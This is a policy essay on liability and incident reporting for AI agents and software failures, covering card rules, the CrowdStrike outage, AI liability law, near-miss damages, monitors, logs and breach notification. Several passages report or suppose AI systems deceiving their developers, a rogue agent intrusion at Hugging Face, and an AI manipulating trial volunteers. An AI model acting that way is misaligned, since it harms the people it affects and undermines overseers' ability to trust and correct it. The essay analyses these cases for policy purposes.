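- Visa and Mastercard both released tools for managing agent risk, and in September they were working with Ant International on a shared way to identify agents (Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*).
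- EMVCo, which the major networks own, published a draft standard in September for storing what a consumer has approved. According to Chargeflow, it doesn't address liability.
- American Express promised in April that it would "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error. Examples include buying the wrong size or using the wrong merchant (Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026)).

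American Express can't repair somebody else's agent, but it could refuse to register one that makes too many mistakes. It will have a good reason to refuse if it bears the losses itself. It had not said whether shops would have to share them.

Chargeflow found no law in force in November that assigned liability for purchases an agent makes on its own. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose when an agent must ask for confirmation, but would not allocate chargeback losses. At a banking conference that month, a New York enforcement attorney gave the opinion that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

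A rule modelled on the chip-card shift could make the attorney's proposal workable. The provider would have to record the customer's instructions in a signed form and send them with the order. The provider would pay if the purchase fell outside those instructions or if it had kept no record of them. The customer would pay for a purchase within the instructions, and the shop would pay if it sent something other than what the agent had ordered. If the instructions set a limit of $40 and the agent bought an $80 filter, software could settle the dispute immediately. If the agent bought the wrong filter for $35, someone might still have to read the instructions.

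Suppose a provider handles 100,000 purchases a month and gets 1% of them wrong, at an average cost of $50. The errors cost $50,000 a month. A check that halves them for $15,000 a month would prevent $25,000 in losses, so it is worth buying, but the provider would save money only if it bore more than 60% of the losses. The provider could soon tell from the thousand or so disputes each month whether the check was working. The disputes would also give people who test monitors a supply of real failures, which they badly need. Some customers who regret a purchase would falsely blame the agent, so the signed instructions would protect the provider too.

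Such a rule would cover only card payments. A business is generally bound by a wire payment, even one that nobody authorised, if its bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith (Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026)). Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay without human involvement and has no chargebacks. A provider liable for mistakes on card payments might steer its agents towards such a system, where the customer would bear the loss.

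## The CrowdStrike outage: contracts that cap what vendors owe

Card networks used their private rulebook to put losses on whoever had failed to install a cheap fix. Software companies also assign losses privately, through customer contracts, but they write the contracts themselves and usually leave most of the loss with the buyer. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how large that loss can be.

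CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches its customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July the company sent the Windows version a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The file made Falcon try to read a 21st input from a list of only 20, so it tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. Because Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. An automated check had wrongly passed the file, and CrowdStrike had sent it to customers everywhere at once instead of trying it on a few first.

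Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, fewer than 1% of those in use. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that. Its estimate excludes losses to smaller companies, stranded passengers, and patients whose hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.1 billion.

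### Delta's $500 million

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights after the outage and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million (Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024)). CrowdStrike bases that figure on a limit in its contract with Delta. If the limit applies, Delta will recover less than 2% of what it says it lost.

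Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit blaming Delta's negligence for the length of the disruption. According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, CrowdStrike maintains that Delta refused help and had flawed systems that made the outage worse. Other airlines did recover faster. There is an economic case for leaving some of the loss with customers, because they would have less reason to prepare for a failure if CrowdStrike had to pay for everything. But CrowdStrike could have tested the file on one computer at almost no cost, which Delta could not have done.

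Georgia courts generally don't enforce such a limit against gross negligence, so Delta has to show something worse than an ordinary mistake. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim, along with a computer trespass claim based on its allegation that CrowdStrike forced the update through an unauthorised back door. She dismissed part of Delta's fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). The ruling establishes only that Delta's allegations would support a claim if they are true. Press reports up to early December 2026 mention no verdict or settlement.

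Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive, told the trade magazine Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on lawyers than it recovers.

Others have tried to pass on their losses with mixed results:

- In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's investors, who had not sufficiently alleged that its executives meant to mislead them or were severely reckless (Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026)).
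- The same month, another judge let Delta's passengers pursue some claims against the airline (Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).
- United Airlines says seven insurers paid its claim and an eighth refused its $5 million share (Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026)). The insurer replies that third parties had already fully compensated United (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

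A liability cap can leave a vendor with no financial reason under its contracts to prevent an outage. Suppose that trying each update on a few machines first costs a vendor $10 million a year and eliminates a 1% annual chance of a $5.4 billion outage. That saves customers an average of $54 million a year. If the vendor owes only 2% of their losses, it saves about $1.1 million a year in damages, far less than the $10 million it spends on testing.

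Even when a contract caps what a vendor owes, the risk to its share price might give it a reason to test its updates. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value, more than $25 billion, in the weeks after the outage, though they later recovered and nearly all its customers stayed. A 1% chance of even a temporary fall that size should have justified a good deal of testing. CrowdStrike, like OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion, probably misjudged the risk, and after the outage it began releasing the type of file that caused it in stages. Caps do more harm where a failure would never make the news, because the vendor then has less reason to fear for its share price.

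### Why software makers rarely pay

Policy writer Dean Ball's essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, describes a "liability wall" around software. Vendors offer their products as is and require customers to accept a long contract that disclaims responsibility. Makers of physical goods used similar disclaimers until American courts stopped enforcing them in the mid-20th century, but software makers kept theirs.

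A customer could try to avoid the contract by suing in tort, the branch of law for wrongs that don't depend on an agreement. But under the economic loss rule, a customer who suffered only financial loss, with no injury or damage to other property, generally can't recover it in tort. Courts worry that one mistake could otherwise produce endless claims, and they expect businesses to divide financial risks by contract. Bad software mostly causes financial loss, so victims are usually left with the contract, which disclaims liability for that loss. CrowdStrike argued that Georgia law barred Delta's tort claims too (ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*).

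Victims who get past the rule usually have to prove negligence, meaning the vendor took less care than a reasonable company would. All large programs contain errors, and lawyers have struggled to say how many a careful developer would miss. Delta's case is unusually strong on this point because Delta can point to one simple test that CrowdStrike skipped.

Ball thinks this exemption helped make software the main source of American growth for two decades, and he would keep it for traditional programs. It lets a small company release something useful without first insuring against every way customers might rely on it. He doubts the exemption will last for AI. No statute protects software in general, and courts have already made exceptions. Snap, for example, had to defend a lawsuit over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

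### The same terms in AI

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have limited what each company owes a customer to roughly the previous twelve months' fees. In May, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, recorded a limit on liability and a disclaimer of warranties in Anthropic's terms for developers. It rated a provision in the Claude.ai terms about users' responsibility for what agents do as more severe.

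Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays a developer $200,000 a year for an agent, and the agent corrupts the accounts of the firm's clients. Repairs cost the firm $2 million and the clients $3 million. The firm can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The clients have no contract with the developer, so they will sue the firm, whose own contract may cap what it owes them. If that cap is $500,000 in total, the clients bear $2.5 million of the cost, the firm $2.3 million and the developer $0.2 million. The developer bears only 4% of the cost, though it could probably have prevented the error for the least money.

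Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have promised to defend business customers who are sued because a model's output copied someone's work. Developers can estimate this risk better than customers can because they choose the training data, and fear of lawsuits was putting customers off. Microsoft's promise applies only if the customer keeps certain content filters on. This resembles the chip-card rule, since the customer bears the loss if it has turned off a safeguard that was easy to keep on. A developer could offer similar terms for agents, covering damage up to a high limit if the deployer had kept the recommended monitor running. The offer would also give buyers evidence that the developer is confident in its agent.

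Ball would extend this kind of bargaining. He imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each use, with better terms for a florist than for a hospital, and developers receiving protection from tort claims in exchange. The contracts could include compensation for third parties. One reader replied that the hardest disputes are between a careless developer and a victim who has no contract with it. Hugging Face was in roughly that victim's position. Two companies drafting a contract have little reason to offer third parties much compensation, so lawmakers would have to set a minimum.

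### How the law is moving

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, focuses on transparency and limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to LawAI, a research group. That is at most 0.1% of the damage in a billion-dollar incident, although victims can still sue under ordinary law.

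The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped victims prove negligence by letting courts order companies to hand over evidence and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay if a defect kills or injures someone, or damages their private property or data, even if it wasn't careless. No contract can exclude this liability. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for work, so it would not have helped Delta, Hugging Face or the bookkeeping firm.

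American courts have moved furthest towards holding vendors liable in cases of physical harm, where the economic loss rule doesn't apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury has heard the case and no appeal court has reviewed her ruling. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, and OpenAI's defence relied partly on its terms of use.

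Two other rulings make it harder for a company to blame its AI. A Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, because the summaries are Google's own content (Techdirt, July 2026). In August, Techdirt reported that the US Ninth Circuit appeals court had decided that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, which leaves the harder problem of deciding which person.

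In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A Senate proposal would instead limit technology firms' liability, and the privacy group EPIC has criticized it in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

Anthropic's position has changed somewhat. In 2024 it told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and that contributed to the harm. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) argued that complying with a federal safety law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. In October Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that a leaked draft bill from the company would preserve state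 common law on liability. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft still overrode too much other state law.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Liability isn't one of the five, but he wants any federal bill to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is a real concession, because a safe harbour would be worth a lot to a developer. But it mostly preserves existing law, under which victims must usually prove negligence and a developer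 can cap what it owes its own customers.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

All these rules assume that the loser can pay. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve that chance. The expected savings are:

- for society: 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion
- for the firm: 0.5% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

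After paying for the safeguard, society would gain $4 billion, but the firm would lose $0.75 billion by buying it. This is true even if courts were certain to hold the firm fully liable, because the firm can't lose more than it has. If the disaster would ruin the firm's business anyway, liability gives the firm no additional reason to buy the safeguard.

The problem is worse for safeguards that limit the damage instead of preventing the incident. A monitor that stops a runaway agent early might reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion. With a 1% chance of an incident, the monitor is worth $9 billion to society but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way.

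The $1 billion safeguard would pay for itself only at a firm worth at least $200 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth far more than that, so the largest companies have more financial reason to adopt the safeguard than a start-up with a similar model does. A large company can still limit its liability by putting a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets, though courts sometimes hold the parent company liable anyway.

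Compulsory insurance could make a small firm pay for more of its risk through premiums. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers backing away from AI, and no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making the developer pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When a failure does modest harm but reveals a risk of something far worse, he would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that the developer risked. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it struggles to find volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Several suffer side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them, but the case also shows that the system deceives people when honest methods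 fail, and a more capable system might wait for a better opportunity.

Let H be the harm from the catastrophe and n the number of near misses we expect for each one. To charge the firm for the whole expected harm, a court should award:

H / n for each near miss

If the harm H is $1 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the award for each near miss is $1 billion, which a $50 billion firm can pay. With only ten near misses, each award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the firm is worth. If there are n near misses for each catastrophe and M is the most a firm and its insurers can pay, the awards can fully cover harms up to n × M. Weil concludes that ten near misses would probably be too few for the most extreme risks.

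They could still help. With ten near misses for each catastrophe, the firm in the example faces about a 10% chance of a near miss that costs it its entire $50 billion. If the safeguard also halves that chance, it saves the firm about $2.75 billion in total, including the earlier $0.25 billion. The firm would buy the safeguard for $1 billion but not for $4 billion, even though it would still be worth that price to society. With two near misses for each catastrophe, the total saving is only about $0.75 billion, so the firm would refuse the safeguard even at $1 billion.

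The calculation holds only if the safeguard reduces near misses and catastrophes by the same proportion. A developer could instead train its models to avoid the kinds of failure that lead to lawsuits. If that hides a tendency to deceive without removing it, the developer will pay less while the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

Courts would also have to estimate the risk, and no agreed method exists. Ball says that high-quality quantitative models of catastrophic AI risks are lacking, and that managers tend to ignore such extreme costs instead of spending money to avoid them. Two juries looking at the Hugging Face intrusion could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil recognises the difficulty and wants safety researchers to develop better estimates.

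American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If a victim proved $2 million in losses, a ninefold award would be $18 million, far short of $1 billion. Legislatures could instead set fines for near misses, which would avoid that limit, but a regulator would have to find the near misses.

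Weil argues that heavy liability would slow innovation only when expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when developers should hold back. This is mostly right, but developers don't collect all the benefits. If a model is worth $10 billion to its users and earns its developer $2 billion, a $3 billion liability bill would stop a release that was beneficial overall. The developer could recover some of the difference by raising prices, but probably not all of it. Weil accepts that developers might move to more lenient countries, and that liability won't fund research that benefits every developer.

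His proposal would give victims a stronger reason to sue. Hugging Face preferred not to sue, but the chance of a very large award would have attracted lawyers willing to work for a share of it.

### Monitors and logs as evidence

Weil would also replace negligence with strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. They usually reserve it for uncommon activities, and training a frontier model fits that description better than using one does.

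The choice of rule affects how good a monitor a firm buys. Suppose a deployer's agent would cause outsiders $10 million of expected harm without a monitor, and courts consider a firm careful if it uses the kind of monitor that most of its competitors use. All figures are in millions of dollars a year:

| Choice | Cost of monitor | Harm that remains | Firm's total cost under negligence | Firm's total cost under strict liability |
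|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Usual monitor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Better monitor | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The better monitor has the lowest combined cost to the firm and outsiders, which the last column also shows. Under negligence, a firm buys the usual monitor because it then owes nothing for the $4 million of harm that remains. Under strict liability, it buys the better one. A court could get the same result under negligence by requiring the better monitor, but only if it knew that the monitor existed and what it could do. LawAI also argues in another article that liability can reward the best precautions instead of merely reasonable ones. Strict liability loses this advantage if the firm can't pay for the harm.

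Logs can also be used against the firm that keeps them. If a monitor raises 10,000 false alarms a day, a victim's lawyer has many records to search, and one alarm that nobody read may look worse in court than having no monitor at all.

Suppose logs cost a deployer $200,000 a year and save it $500,000 by helping it fix faults, a net gain of $300,000. The deployer also faces a 5% annual chance of a $20 million negligence suit, which it would lose 30% of the time without logs. If it has been careless, logs might raise its chance of losing to 70%. That adds 5% × 40% × $20 million = $400,000 a year in expected damages, which is more than the gain. If it has been careful, logs might lower the chance to 10%, which saves another $200,000 a year. Careful firms would therefore keep logs and careless ones would not, although victims need the careless firms' logs most.

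Evidence from computer security gives this worry some support. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers handling data breaches often told investigators not to put findings or recommendations in writing, in case a court made the company hand them over. This left the companies with less to learn from.

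Strict liability should reduce the problem because victims don't have to prove carelessness, so an unread alarm matters less as evidence. If the careless firm would lose 80% of the time without logs and 90% with them, the logs would cost it only $100,000 in court on average, and it would keep them. But victims still have to prove whose agent harmed them. When an intruder is anonymous, its developer's logs may be the only proof, and strict liability increases what that proof would cost the developer in court.

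American courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but they rarely punish one that never kept any. Making logs secret from courts would encourage companies to keep them but leave victims without evidence. Under a better rule, courts would presume that a firm was at fault if it lacked the logs a careful firm would have kept. In the example, a careless firm without logs would then lose nearly every case instead of 30%, and keeping logs would save it money. The revised European directive comes closer to such a rule. Under its preamble, courts should presume a product defective if it lacks a legally required ability to log its operation.

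## Breach notification laws and AI incident reporting

A developer's logs are little use to victims who don't know that anyone has harmed them. Similarly, people whose personal data had leaked often didn't know, because the company that lost the data usually had no duty to tell them. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to notify them. The state's newer law on AI incidents also relies on disclosure, but to a different audience.

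### California's law of 2002

In February 2002 Joseph Simitian, a first-term member of the California State Assembly, was finishing a modest bill on websites' privacy policies. Less than two days before the deadline, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. One suggested a duty to notify people of unauthorised access to their data, an idea Simitian had already rejected as too ambitious. The other thought it would at least make a good bargaining chip. Simitian told this story at a symposium that the Berkeley Technology Law Journal published as *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009).

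On 5 April hackers got into a state database holding the names and Social Security numbers of about 265,000 state employees. The state discovered the breach a month later and took another two weeks to tell the employees. All 120 members of the legislature were among the victims. Simitian and Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, put the same text into two bills, and opposition nearly vanished. The better-known one, California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), took effect on 1 July 2003.

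California's breach notification law requires a business or state agency to tell residents if an unauthorised person has probably obtained their unencrypted personal data. Exempting encrypted data was a concession to industry, but it also gave firms a reason to encrypt.

California's law soon had effects outside the state. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records, and it notified people elsewhere only after officials in other states protested. The total eventually reached 163,000. Eight more states adopted notification laws that year, and 45 had them by the end of 2009. Alabama became the last state to pass one in 2018.

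### How a letter could make firms more careful

People who receive a breach letter can freeze their credit or close an account. They can also sue the company or take their business elsewhere. Simitian hoped that "shame and cost" would push companies to improve their security before they had a breach to report.

Suppose an undisclosed breach costs a firm $1 million and its customers $4 million. With a 10% chance of a breach each year, the firm would pay up to $100,000 a year to eliminate the risk. If the firm has to notify its customers, and the letters, lawsuits and lost sales raise its loss to $3 million, it would pay up to $300,000 a year. That is still less than the $500,000 a year that prevention is worth to the firm and its customers together.

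Critics doubted that the laws would do much good. The Investment Company Institute, the trade group for investment funds, predicted in its letter *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002) that the bill would neither reduce nor prevent identity theft. The economists Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin later argued that the externality was small because, according to surveys, businesses already bore about 90% of the cost of identity theft. But banks and shops bore much of that cost, often when another company had lost the data.

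### The evidence on identity theft

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) ran the best-known test of these laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*. They used identity thefts that victims reported to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 rather than the number of breaches, because that number goes up when a law forces companies to disclose them. They grouped the reports by state and half-year, for 800 observations. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

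In the working version of the paper, a breach notification law reduced reported identity theft by 5.7% on average (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). The published version puts the reduction at 6.1%. Stricter laws, such as those that let victims sue, did no better than weaker ones, which fits poorly with the theory that firms respond to the threat of lawsuits.

Earlier drafts had reached different results. The 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect. When a trade magazine announced that the laws didn't work, Shostack replied in *Please read more carefully* that the data might not be good enough. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported an estimate of 2% from data up to 2007. More years of data probably improved the estimate, but the results changed enough between drafts to warrant some caution.

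The 5.7% is also hard to interpret because Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a fall in identity thefts caused by breaches, but they analysed thefts from all causes, including stolen wallets. If breaches caused 30% of identity thefts, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean breach-related thefts fell by 19%. That would be a large effect, given how many people ignored the letters these laws required. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters, and fewer than a tenth of the people in the ChoicePoint breach accepted free credit monitoring.

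But comparing states could miss part of the effect. A national company that improved its security because of California's law would also have protected people in Texas, which the study would have counted as a state without a law. The study also can't show whether thefts fell because firms took more care or because victims did. The researchers cite a 2007 study by a Berkeley law clinic as a sign that firms were investing more in security, but they had no data of their own on firms' spending.

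### Did customers and investors punish firms?

Investors usually reacted only briefly to breach disclosures. One study that Romanosky and colleagues review found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the effect soon faded. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a temporary loss of $60 million in market value. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million after a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

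*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests whether customers leave a retailer after a data breach. The theft of 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, America's largest home improvement chain, became public in September 2014. The paper uses debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. Of these stores, 188 had a branch of Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles, so customers could easily switch. The other 114 served as a comparison group.

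Sales at Home Depot stores near a Lowe's did not fall relative to its other stores. Hydari and colleagues conclude that the main mechanism behind breach laws may not work. Their data don't quite support so strong a conclusion, because the margin of error on sales includes a fall of about 16%. The result for customer visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5%. Home Depot's customers also had little reason to leave, since banks generally refund card fraud. An earlier study they cite did find that another retailer's customers spent less through the breached channel, though the effect faded.

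Breach notification laws probably reduced identity theft somewhat, but there is little sign that customers left breached firms in large numbers. The laws may still have made firms more careful through legal costs and managers' fear of embarrassment. *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible* (Winn, 2009) notes that a regulator spoke of emerging evidence of deterrence but cited no data.

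### Later rules for security incidents

Breach laws cover only personal data, so a company could still keep quiet about an attack that shut down its factory. Newer rules fill some of that gap:

- In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule covers dangers to the company's own systems and data, so it wouldn't necessarily apply when a company's AI agents attack someone else.
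- The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within three days. The duty starts only once a final rule is in force. CISA proposed one in 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it and then aimed for May 2026.
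- Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report severe security incidents, and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They have 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

CIRCIA also protects companies that report. Regulators can't base a penalty on a report, and nobody can use it as evidence in a lawsuit, although victims can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways.

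### What AI developers have to report

The rules for AI incident reporting are narrower. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA reproduces the California law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate provides the text of the New York law in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, compares the two. The EU's AI Act places a similar reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

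| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
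| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Who else may read it | Legislators, the governor and other agencies, if the state passes it on | Other government bodies, if the office passes it on | Authorities bound by confidentiality |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

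If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both state laws require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those uses.

Both states set a very high threshold for an incident. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A developer whose frontier model's weights were stolen would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result. Smaller developers also have to report incidents, but both laws fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

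The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The law's clause on deception comes closest to covering it, since the agents were looking for a way to pass off their answers as honest. But the clause applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the agents' deception didn't. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards the gap as a mistake.

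OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Widening the law's definition of an incident would be an obvious first step.

No official count of reports filed so far is public. California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, and both go to the governor and legislators. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies train models this large.

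### Telling governments instead of victims

Breach laws rely mostly on publicity. Some states cap fines for violations at $10,000 or $25,000, which would do little to deter a large company. The AI laws have larger fines, but they keep the reports from the people most likely to pressure the developer. Californians can't obtain the reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and legislators may receive only redacted versions.

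The difference matters most when an agent harms a third party. If an agent steals personal data from a hospital, breach laws generally require the hospital to notify its patients. Neither state law requires the agent's developer to tell the hospital whose agent it was, even if the developer finds out from its own logs. Without that information, the hospital can't easily sue or negotiate, and the developer avoids the costs that were supposed to make it more careful.

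Outsiders also can't tell when a confidential incident report is missing, because only the company and the government would see it. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make the allegation because those assessments, unlike incident reports, were supposed to be public. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

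Some secrecy is justified, because a public report might explain a weakness that other developers haven't fixed, and companies may write more candidly for a few officials than for the press. Governments can also act on confidential reports. But victims can still be told. California's breach law lets companies delay notices when the police need time, and an AI law could do the same. Notices about AI intrusions would also be less likely to be ignored than breach letters, because many would go to businesses with security staff.

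Some breach laws require notice to regulators or credit agencies as well as victims, according to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. AI laws could likewise require notice to both regulators and victims.

### Why a firm might stop looking

A duty to report detected incidents can discourage developers from looking for them. Suppose a developer's agents cause ten incidents a year and its monitor catches three. A better monitor would catch eight and cost an extra $200,000. Catching an incident early saves the developer $200,000 in repairs, so without a reporting duty, the better monitor would save $1 million on the five extra incidents and be worth buying. But if reporting each incident costs the developer more than $160,000, the better monitor would cost more than it saves.

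Now suppose the developer must report every incident it finds, and each report costs $300,000 in legal work, awkward questions and bad publicity. It then loses a net $100,000 on every incident it catches. The better monitor would leave the developer $700,000 worse off, and the developer might even be tempted to switch off the old one.

This problem is fairly small under current state laws, because a developer can hardly overlook 50 deaths. It's more serious when a model deceives its developer, because perhaps only the developer's own monitoring would reveal the deception. The problem would also grow if lawmakers extended the reporting duty to smaller incidents, as they probably should.

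Companies sometimes hide breaches they have found. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet, and didn't disclose the breach for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Those penalties probably discourage cover-ups, but they don't apply to a company that never looked for a breach.

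Lawyers can also keep findings from being written down, as the interviews with breach investigators showed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that even insurers' claims files often don't record which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded. SB 53 might not fill that gap. Its reporting form must have fields for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to cover which monitors were running or whether anyone read their alerts.

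### Rewarding companies that look

Making reporting cheaper can encourage detection. If protection from lawsuits and publicity cut the cost of a report to $50,000, the developer in the example would gain $550,000 a year from the better monitor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep reports out of public records, but unlike CIRCIA, they don't stop victims from using the reports in court, so a company still faces much of the legal risk of putting an incident in writing.

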